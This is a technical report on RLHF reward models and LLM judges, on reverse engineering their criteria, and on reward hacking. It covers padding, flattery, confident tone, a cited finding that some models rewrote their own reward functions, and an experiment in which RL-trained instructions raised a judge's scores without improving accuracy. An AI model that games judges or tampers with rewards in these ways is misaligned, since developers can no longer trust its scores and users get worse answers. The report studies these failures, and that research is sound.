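# Reverse engineering preference models with reinforcement learning, and the use of learned judges as reward signals

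## How a learned model comes to stand in for human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's preferences between answers. People cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. A learned judge is any trained model whose score stands in for human judgement. Developers also use learned judges to pick the best of several drafts and to rank finished models.

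All of this depends on the score tracking quality, meaning whatever the judge's builders wanted it to measure. But the judge makes errors, and training pushes towards high scores whether or not the answers deserve them. Researchers now study how far reinforcement learning can raise a judge's score without improving the answers. Some also optimise against a judge to find out what its score rewards.

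### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe, set out in Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has three steps and goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a text-predicting model on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it replies to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect human comparisons of answers (for 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case) and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning (on 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT) to adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

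Given the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", the fine-tuned model might write two answers. One explains that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperatures, the other that cold air dries out the loaf. An annotator reads both and picks the first. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that annotators compare two outputs at a time, rather than mark each one, because people give marks inconsistently. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

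A reward model is a model trained on such pairwise preferences that gives an answer a single number. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number. The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the annotators' choices. If the two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 is the logistic function of the difference:

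$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1 + 0.368)$, or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. The loss on the starch pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the starch answer one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. In the second case, the next adjustment moves the two scores towards the right order.

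This formula depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. The data record which answer won but not why. If longer answers win most comparisons, a reward model can reduce its loss by scoring longer answers higher. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the surface features that reward models tend to overfit.

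### Training against the score

The language model now becomes the policy: the model under training, seen as a distribution over answers. The judge's score becomes the proxy score, the quantity that training raises. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the policy from before training, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \right)$$

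The first term is the average proxy score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To compute the divergence in nats, one samples answers from the policy and averages $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, using natural logarithms. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 nats, weighted by how often the policy now gives it. The penalty is heaviest on answers that the starting model would almost never have written.

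The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises distance from the starting model. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The same factor applies whether the extra point came from a better explanation of starch or from a quirk of the reward model. Developers add the penalty to hold off over-optimisation, the stretch of training in which the proxy score still rises while quality falls. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it contains no information about quality, so the score determines the direction.

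Best-of-n is a cruder way to optimise, without training the model. It samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If four answers to the bread question score 1.3, 2.3, 0.4 and 1.9, the user gets the second. The selected answers form a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n suits small amounts of optimisation but becomes impractical at the larger KL divergences that reinforcement learning can reach.

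Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the judge scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The four bread scores above become −0.24, 1.15, −1.50 and 0.59. A policy-gradient step then makes the words in answers with positive values more likely and the words in answers with negative values less likely, in proportion to these values, with a cap on how much any one step can change. GRPO uses the group's mean as the baseline, so it doesn't need the extra network that older algorithms train to predict the expected reward.

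Because of the division, a difference of a hundredth of a point can drive a full-sized update, which matters when the judge is imperfect. If the four scores had been a hundred times closer together, the normalised values would have been the same. Lambert notes that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose scores barely vary, and that one variant of GRPO drops it for this reason.

### Language models as judges

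A reward model outputs only a number. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers in words and numbers; papers on training often call it a generative reward model. It typically receives the question, two answers and some instructions, writes a short comparison, and then picks one answer or declares a tie.

Judgements from a model are attractive because they are much cheaper than human ones. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a judgement from a frontier model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human preference data are noisy with little bias, while data from models have little noise and more bias. Bias does more harm in a reward signal, because noise largely averages out over thousands of updates, whereas a consistent error shifts every update in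 the same direction.

LLM judges also gained far more from size than single-number reward models did in the tests of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Single-number models did better among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One family of LLM judges improved from an average of 0.59 across seven preference test sets at 7 billion parameters to 0.70 at 32 billion.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often skip the judge, since a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. No program can do that for the bread question, let alone for medical advice or an essay. Rubrics are an attempt to make such answers partly checkable. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational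 measurement and describes its most fine-grained form as a set of yes-or-no propositions about whether an answer does particular things, not how well it does them.

Gunjal and colleagues turned such lists into a reward. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 otherwise, then

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose the bread rubric has one of each: the answer attributes staling to starch recrystallising (essential), explains that fridge temperatures speed this up (important), and recommends the freezer instead (optional). An answer that meets the first and last scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer. They then trained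 a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which did better in their first experiments than adding up the criteria.

In the version published in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, over training on an LLM judge's direct ratings. The larger gain came on HealthBench, which resembles the training reward in that it grades answers against rubrics. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice with known answers, so its scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. The two tests also differ in subject, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the grading method or the subject explains the difference in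 gains.

Model developers have taken up these methods quickly. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek had its model judge its own answers to open-ended questions, with a vote over several judgements. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company replaced single-number reward models with rubric-guided data and an LLM judge for tasks that are hard to verify. The judge is the policy itself, which reinforcement learning trains to answer and to judge at the same time. DeepSeek calls the resulting scoring highly robust, but a judge with the same weights as the policy may tend to miss the policy's mistakes.

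Others keep the judge separate. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained a 235-billion-parameter model as the judge, had it compare every pair of sampled answers to a prompt, and adjusted the reward for length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also used a length penalty, because its judge favoured longer answers. It rewarded pairwise verdicts because scoring each answer separately put a whole group's scores within about a quarter of the reward range. Even so, the first recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge, though a later recipe improved throughout training.

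*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) begins, "Rubrics are quietly becoming reward functions." A rubric used this way makes the reward easier to inspect, but it is still a proxy objective that the policy optimises. A fixed checklist can omit what matters, and the judge can mark its items wrongly.

### Checking one judge with another

To find out whether a rising proxy score means better answers, researchers need a second measurement that was not used in training. Human raters are the natural choice, but they are expensive. Checking 1,000 answers at each of 20 points in one training run takes 20,000 judgements, which at Lambert's prices would cost at least $20,000 with people and under $200 with a model. A proper experiment also repeats the run with different judges, penalties and model sizes, which multiplies the cost. Most studies therefore use a reference judge, a stronger or fixed model whose scores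 stand in for quality. Papers often call it the "gold" model, which overstates its accuracy.

Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and tracked its score on the second. Past a certain point, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts this design to rubrics, using one judge to supply the reward and a separate panel of judges to check the result.

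Such an experiment detects only the errors that the two judges do not share. Both halves of a split dataset come from the same annotators. If those annotators preferred a confident tone, both reward models learn to reward confidence, and a policy that only becomes more confident will appear to have improved. The reference judge can also give low scores to answers that people would have liked, so the gap between the two scores is not a strict lower bound on the harm done. Optimisation also moves the policy towards unusual answers, where the reference judge's scores may not match human judgement even if they do for ordinary answers.

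Some developers do check directly against people. Beam's developers tracked their model on an in-house arena, a ranking built from head-to-head comparisons. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the arena predicted that Beam would beat a rival model 56.5% of the time, and the figure from human raters was 56.3%. This close agreement is good evidence that the arena worked for that pair of models. However, both figures are averages over many answers from a finished model, and errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The agreement does not establish that the arena would have stayed accurate for a policy trained to win it.

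Training doesn't measure an answer's quality directly. The objective contains the score and a distance, best-of-n sorts by the score, and GRPO compares scores within a group. The starch answer becomes more likely only because it scored 2.3. If the policy produces an answer that scores 3.0 for reasons no annotator would endorse, training raises that answer's probability even more. Experiments are needed to determine how often policies produce such answers and how much of a rise in score they explain.

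## What it means to reverse engineer a preference model

Reverse engineering a reward model can mean exploiting it or describing it. An optimiser can exploit the model by finding answers that score well, even if nobody knows why they do. Describing the model requires recovering its criteria well enough to predict how it will score new answers.

An optimiser can exploit a reward model even if nobody has described how the model works. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a robot that exploited its reward model by moving between the camera and the object it had to grasp. The training procedure only tried movements and reinforced the ones that scored well, so any explanation of why they scored well had to come from people examining the result.

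People can also describe a model without finding a way to exploit it. If a study established that a reward model scores answers on factual accuracy and almost nothing else, the description would be successful, but an optimiser could raise the score only by getting more facts right. Even if a description does include a flaw, someone still has to test whether a policy trained on the score would learn to exploit it.

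### Recovering the criteria

In March 2026 OpenAI published ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a method for describing reward models. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, take a reward model and a fixed LLM judge, and search for the rubric that brings the judge's preferences closest to the reward model's:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, y_1, y_2}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\left( p_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric}) \right) \right]$$

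The KL divergence here compares the reward model's and the judge's probabilities for the same pair of answers. If the reward model gives the starch answer an 80% chance of winning, the pair adds nothing to the total when the judge also gives 80%, 0.19 nats when it gives 50%, and 0.83 nats when it gives 20%. A judge that strongly favors the wrong answer therefore adds much more to the total than one that is undecided.

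The model under training writes rubrics instead of answers. In each round, it writes a batch of candidate rubrics, each with its own criteria and scoring scheme. The judge applies every rubric to a set of answer pairs, and a rubric's reward is how closely the resulting preferences agree with the reward model's. A reinforcement learning update then makes the model more likely to write rubrics that earned high rewards. Finally, the round's attempts are reviewed, and the prompt for the next round is rewritten with notes on what worked and what didn't.

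Sodhi and colleagues ran this on reward models for two populations: Population A, which resembles ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B, made up of experts who know OpenAI's policies better. With the best rubrics for Population A, the judge chose the same answer as the reward model on about 76% of pairs held out from training, where guessing would give 50%. Rubrics trained on the users' original choices instead reached about 64% accuracy. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths over noise in people's choices and so gives rubrics a cleaner target. That is plausible, but elsewhere in the post accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it does here too, the rubrics trained on users' choices were scored against a target they weren't trained on, which would explain some of the gap.

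The rubrics for Population A put relevance and concrete deliverables (code, lists, names, steps) above accuracy. One describes deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". They also favour answers that accept the user's premise and take a confident, affirming tone, and they penalise refusing to guess. The rubrics for Population B emphasise following instructions and getting facts right, and they penalise claims to have done things the model can't do, such as sending an email. We can't attribute all of this contrast to the people, because the two populations also saw different prompts and answers.

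Another test used a reward model for web pages and compared pages with the same content but different visual designs. The recovered rubric ranked content, layout and typography above functionality. In one example, the reward model preferred the page with the stronger layout even though its buttons were broken. The model was trained on human raters' comparisons of aesthetics, so it may have correctly predicted their taste for that page. The preference becomes a flaw when a developer uses the score to train a model to build working websites.

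The rubric itself may explain only part of the 76%. For Population B, the early rubrics contained explicit overrides, such as a cap on the overall score for an answer with invented references. Later rubrics replaced most of these with percentage weights. After about 600 steps, most of the weights were gone too, and the rubrics left it largely to the judge to combine the criteria. Agreement with the reward model improved over the same period. Simpler rubrics may be easier to apply correctly, as Sodhi and colleagues argue, but a rubric that leaves the weighing to the judge omits part of the decision rule.

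In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in a related method. They took lists of principles that a language model had extracted from preference data and applied each list in two ways. In one, an LLM judge read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, the answer was decided by a majority vote across the individual principles. Using the same principles, the two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs. Models also interpreted single principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model repeated the task. A list of criteria, including ARGO's rubrics, therefore predicts verdicts only in combination with the model that applies it.

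The lists came from inverse constitutional AI, a method that Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues introduced in 2024. It looks for the principles behind existing feedback, whereas constitutional AI uses written principles to produce feedback. It uses no reinforcement learning or reward model. A language model is given individual pairs of answers, along with which answer the annotators chose, and proposes reasons for the choice. The procedure then clusters similar reasons, takes one from each cluster, tests how well each predicts the annotators' choices, and keeps those that help predict them.

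Findeis and colleagues also compared their annotator with the same language model without any principles. On a standard set of human preferences, the principles made little difference because the model already shared most of those preferences. So they reversed every label, marking the worse answer as preferred. On 324 held-out pairs, agreement with the reversed labels was 34% without principles and 61% with them. This is a much better test because the model could not have matched the reversed labels by following its existing preferences. ARGO's agreement figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same comparison of its judge with and without a rubric.

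A principle can predict annotators' choices without being the reason for them. In the same set of human preferences, choosing the answer with a numbered list matched the annotators' choice in 73% of the pairs where the principle applied, which made up 12% of all pairs. Annotators may like numbered lists, or better answers may contain them more often. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show causation and that several sets of principles may fit the same data equally well.

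ARGO also trains against a score. It uses agreement as a proxy for a good explanation, but a rubric could gain agreement through wording that happens to push the judge the right way. Held-out pairs guard against memorised examples but not against this problem. Sodhi and colleagues name two other limits. ARGO finds one rubric for a whole domain, which is too coarse when sales reports and legal documents call for different standards. It is also unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training on the edited version would remove the corresponding behaviour from the resulting policy. That experiment would test whether the rubric describes something that drives training.

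### What comparisons leave undetermined

Fitting a reward model is already an attempt to describe people from their choices, and some facts about their preferences leave no trace in comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$$

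The extra $f(x)$ cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's. Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a question about bread at 2.3 and 1.3. Another scores them at 102.3 and 101.3 but gives answers to a tax question the same scores as the first model. Both models predict the same choice on every pair, so no number of comparisons can tell us which is right. The data determine only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

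This ambiguity does no harm in ordinary training. In the best policy under the KL penalty, adding $f(x)$ multiplies the unnormalized probability of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which normalization removes. GRPO also removes $f(x)$ by subtracting the group's mean reward. The constants matter to a developer who discards every answer scoring below 2.0, or who concludes from average scores that a model handles bread questions better than tax questions. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons between items are meaningful only where similar training comparisons connect them. If annotators only compared poems with poems and code with code, the data don't determine how a poem should score relative to a program.

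The size of a score difference also needs careful interpretation. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying all the score differences and the noise in people's choices by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. The usual formula fixes the noise so that a one-point lead always means a 73% chance of winning. But the same 73% could come from careful annotators with a mild preference or careless ones with a strong preference. A point of proxy score therefore measures how predictable people's choices are and doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in quality.

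Some inconsistency among annotators is useful. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy choices can reveal how far apart two options are, while perfectly consistent choices reveal only their order. If 73% of annotators choose the starch answer, its lead is one point, but if all of them do, the lead could be five points or fifty. The result assumes unlimited data and annotators who err exactly as the formula predicts.

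Real annotators' choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training still settles on the closest set of preferences that does follow it, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Pairs that nobody compared get no weight. A policy under optimisation can produce answers that nobody compared, and their scores then depend on how the reward model generalises.

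The Bradley–Terry reward model that best fits annotators' choices can still rank answers in the wrong order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models annotators who notice some differences more easily than others. Take three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose B's advantage over C is obvious, while A's advantages over both are subtle. Annotators might then choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5%, and B over C 62.2%. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But with equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, and B's win rates add up to 1.097 while A's add up to 1.050. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and more data of the same kind would only make this ranking more certain.

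Xing's model also shows why comparisons alone can't explain an even split between two answers. The answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that annotators rarely notice, such as a subtle factual error. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, Xing found circular patterns that are too large to be sampling noise and that no set of single-number scores can reproduce. These patterns don't prove that attention is the cause, since people with different tastes could also produce them.

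This limits what we can learn about people from ARGO's biases. If a reward model favours a confident tone, a correct rubric will include that preference, but it won't show whether users value confidence or just notice it sooner than they notice a mistake.

### Gaining score without gaining quality

To define exploitation, write $S(\pi)$ for a policy's average proxy score and $Q(\pi)$ for its average quality, both on the same prompts. Optimisation from a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to a new policy $\pi$ changes them by

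$$\Delta S = S(\pi) - S(\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \Delta Q = Q(\pi) - Q(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The unknown constants $f(x)$ cancel from $\Delta S$ because both policies answer the same prompts. If $\Delta S$ is positive and $\Delta Q$ is zero or negative, the optimiser has exploited the judge. If both rise because the answers got better in ways the judge rewards, the improvement is real.

Often the score and the quality both rise, but only part of the score gain comes from the better quality. Score and quality have no common unit, so subtracting one change from the other is meaningless. A better approach is to undo one feature at a time. Suppose adding a correct explanation and a warm opening line to an answer about bread raises its score from 2.3 to 3.0. If deleting the opening line lowers the score to 2.8 and makes the answer no worse, then 0.2 of the 0.7 points came from exploitation, even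 though the answer as a whole improved.

Skalse and colleagues instead call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean three equally important rooms, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks it below. Hackability in this sense is a property of the proxy, so a proxy can be hackable even if no training run exploits it.

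*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by its outcome. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, since a score that was misleading from the outset was never a reasonable proxy. Hacking occurs if optimisation then leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. A policy optimised for speed blocks the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while other cars wait indefinitely. Under this definition, a policy whose score rises sharply while its quality stays flat has not hacked the reward. The definition suits a designer deciding whether to keep the old policy, but it is too lenient for judging whether a higher score means better answers, so a flat result counts as exploitation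 in this report.

Three hypothetical edits to the bread answer test the definition, and each raises the answer's score. The first adds clearer headings without changing any sentences. The gain is exploitation if quality means the correctness of the claims, but an improvement if it means how easily a reader can find and use the information. The comparisons can't settle which meaning to use, so the developer has to choose one before measuring quality. Xing shows that a consistent taste for familiar formats can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still differ from what people would value on reflection.

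Doubling the answer's length by restating the starch explanation in different words leaves its correctness unchanged and makes it slightly less useful, because it takes longer to read. This is exploitation under either meaning of quality. It stops being exploitation only if we define quality as whatever annotators choose. Under that definition, padding is an improvement if annotators tend to choose longer answers, and so is anything else they tend to favor. A judge that predicts annotators perfectly could then never be wrong.

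Flattery is harder to judge. Suppose an answer opens by praising the user's question, and the user enjoys it. The praise makes the answer more immediately satisfying but no more accurate. Xing's standard is the evaluation a person would make after considering everything relevant, which here might include the fact that the model praises every question. Knowing that, some users would still be pleased and others would feel manipulated. Whether the praise improves the answer depends on what quality means, even more than it does for headings, because the user's own approval is part of what is in dispute.

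Exploitation also differs from over-optimisation. A policy can exploit a judge from its first update, while average quality is still rising because other changes are real improvements. When average quality starts to fall, it means only that the harm from exploitation now outweighs the benefit of those improvements.

Tampering changes the judging process. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish interference with the reward function from interference with its inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives three examples: rewriting the reward's source code, influencing the users whose feedback trains a reward model, and manipulating what the reward function receives. An agent that edits the file where a judge stores its scores is tampering, whereas a policy that gets a mistaken score by writing a padded answer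 leaves the judge intact.

The boundary between exploiting a judge and tampering with it is less clear than these examples suggest. Every answer is an input to the judge, and flattery could influence the users who supply the next round of training data. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual distinction "somewhat imprecise". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, but describes these categories as somewhat overlapping. For a model that only writes answers, a workable test is whether the judge would give the answer the same score tomorrow if its weights and instructions stayed the same. If it would, the policy has found a flaw in the judge and has not altered it.

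Evidence that language models tamper with their rewards comes from more contrived settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained models on a series of increasingly gameable environments. Some then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, and further training reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. According to the review, such a curriculum may not arise naturally. A policy can learn to exploit a learned judge without one, just by writing answers and receiving scores.

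A deliberate attack on a judge can produce the same text as training, but it supports a different conclusion. An attacker may use knowledge of how the judge works, and may try things that no policy would write by chance, so a successful attack proves that the judge has a flaw but not that ordinary training would find it. If an optimiser finds the flaw using only scores, then the scores are enough to lead a policy there. Researchers can also combine the two approaches by choosing a judge to attack and using reinforcement learning to find the method, as in the experiment that trained a prompt writer on a judge's scores.

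## The direct experiment: training a prompt writer on a judge's scores

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write instructions for a second model, with an LLM judge's scores as the only reward. The second model reads the instructions and a question, then writes an answer, which the judge grades from 1 to 10 without seeing the instructions. The second model's weights stay frozen, so it acquires no new knowledge or skill. Better instructions might still lead it to write better answers, so we can't tell from a rising score alone whether the answers improved.

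### How the prompt writer learns

Write $q$ for the question, $i$ for a fixed request that asks the prompt writer for advice, $p$ for the instructions it writes, $c$ for the frozen model's answer and $R(q, c)$ for the judge's score. The prompt writer is the policy $\pi$, and training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi(p \mid i, q)} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{frozen}(c \mid p, q)} \left[ R(q, c) \right]$$

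For each question drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, the prompt writer produces instructions, the frozen model answers, and the judge scores the answer. The scores are then averaged. The instructions are not an input to $R$ and affect the reward only through the answer, so the same answer gets the same reward whether the instructions are sensible advice or unreadable.

Training works on pairs. For each question the prompt writer produces two sets of instructions, $p$ and $p'$. The frozen model writes one answer under each, $c$ and $c'$, and the judge scores both. The loss, which Alazraki and colleagues adapted from a 2024 method called Contrastive Policy Gradient, is

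$$\mathcal{L} = \left( R(q, c) - R(q, c') - \beta \left[ \ln \frac{\pi(p \mid i, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid i, q)} - \ln \frac{\pi(p' \mid i, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p' \mid i, q)} \right] \right)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the prompt writer before training, and each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made a set of instructions. Suppose $p$ and $p'$ lead to answers to the bread question that score 8 and 7. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is 1. An update lowers the loss by making $p$ more likely relative to $p'$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss reaches zero once training has multiplied the odds of $p$ against $p'$ by $e^2$, or about 7. The usual KL-penalised objective gives the same factor for a one-point lead, so minimising the loss moves the policy towards the same solution.

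If both answers score 8, the loss starts at zero and the pair produces no update. Unlike GRPO, this loss doesn't rescale the scores, so a three-point gap produces a larger update than a one-point gap. A single answer is a noisy test of a set of instructions, since the frozen model may write a good answer even when the instructions are bad. But the loss is a squared error, so over many samples the best fit is to the average score for each set of instructions.

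The penalty applies to the instructions, not the answers. It still limits how far the answers move from those that the untrained writer's instructions would produce, because passing two distributions through the same frozen model can't increase the KL divergence between them. It doesn't limit how far the answers can be from those the frozen model gives without instructions. Alazraki and colleagues also kept the penalty weak because the instructions did not need to read well.

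The experiment involved training three pipelines, all with Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+ as the judge. In the first, Command R7B, a small Cohere model, wrote instructions for another copy of itself. In the second, it wrote them for the 35-billion-parameter Command R. In the third, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote them for Llama 3.1 70B.

The training questions came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 single questions from older datasets. The test was MT-Bench, which has 160 questions, 20 in each of eight topics. Half are opening questions, and half are follow-ups that ask the model to revise its first answer under new constraints. A training run used at most 128,000 scores from the judge.

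### Scores from the judges

The average MT-Bench score rose in every pipeline. The figures below are means of five runs, with the 95% confidence intervals that Alazraki and colleagues report for each frozen model.

| Frozen model | Prompt writer | Without instructions | With instructions | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 | 0.22 to 1.00 |
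| Command R (35B) | Command R7B | 7.83 | 8.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.59 |

All three intervals exclude zero, though Llama's barely does. The gains for the two larger models are near the bottom of their intervals, which suggests that the intervals and the five-run means come from different calculations.

Alazraki and colleagues also tried five existing methods that edit an answer after the model has written it, for example by padding it. The best of these raised Command R7B's score to 7.61, well below the 7.93 reached with reinforcement learning. For Llama, the best edit reached 8.17, only 0.05 below reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised scores on follow-up questions about as much as on opening questions for the two Command models, and more for Llama, even though UltraFeedback contains no follow-ups.

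The gains were very uneven across topics. Command R7B's maths score rose from 3.43 to 6.51, its coding score from 6.33 to 7.49 and its reasoning score from 5.25 to 5.89. Those three topics account for about 95% of its total gain. Its writing, extraction and humanities scores hardly changed, but they had started around 8.5 or above and had little room to rise. Llama's small average gain of 0.16 came almost entirely from reasoning, which rose from 5.19 to 6.64, while its maths and coding scores fell by 0.25 and 0.21.

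Most of the gain does not depend on tailoring the instructions to the question. Command R7B still scored 7.76 when the prompt writer did not see the question. It scored 7.70, retaining nearly two-thirds of the gain, when the prompt writer also received no request and so could write anything. Command R scored 8.14 and 8.13 under the same two conditions, compared with 8.18 for the full method. The training seems mainly to have produced a way of answering that the judge scores highly on almost any question.

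The results compare the trained prompt writer against giving no instructions and against editing the answers, but not against the same prompt writer before training. Some of the 0.64 gain may therefore be what any competent exam advice would have added. Such advice probably doesn't account for most of the gain, because an untrained model that isn't shown a request is unlikely to write useful advice, and the trained one still produced a gain of 0.41 in that condition.

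The instructions also worked on models other than the one the prompt writer was trained for. Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.21 and 8.19 with the two prompt writers trained for Command models, practically the same as the 8.22 it reached with its own. The effect was weaker in the other direction. Command R7B reached only 7.40 with the writer trained for Llama.

Transfer to other judges matters more for assessing quality. Alazraki and colleagues graded Command R7B's answers with three judges not used in training. The instructions raised the average score from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. The five editing methods lowered the score in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark with different questions and a 0–100 scale, the instructions raised the score from 58.3 to 61.8 with the training judge and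 from 27.6 to 28.8 with GPT-4. Alazraki and colleagues note that the GPT-4 gain is within the standard deviations.

The transfer to other judges may mean that the answers are really better, or only that the judges have similar preferences, and comparing their scores can't show which. A researcher who used any of the three as a reference judge would have measured between half and three-quarters of the original gain, as far as the judges' scales can be compared. A standard text filter missed most of the answers, and expert readers flagged 14% of them as manipulated, compared with 12% of ordinary answers.

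### Quality of the answers

Maths and reasoning questions have known solutions, so Alazraki and colleagues could check the final answers without a judge. The instructions did not detectably change accuracy. Across the three frozen models, 45.9% of the answers were correct without the instructions and 44.2% with them. MT-Bench has 40 such questions, so one run of the three models produces 120 answers per condition, and the difference of 1.7 percentage points is about two answers.

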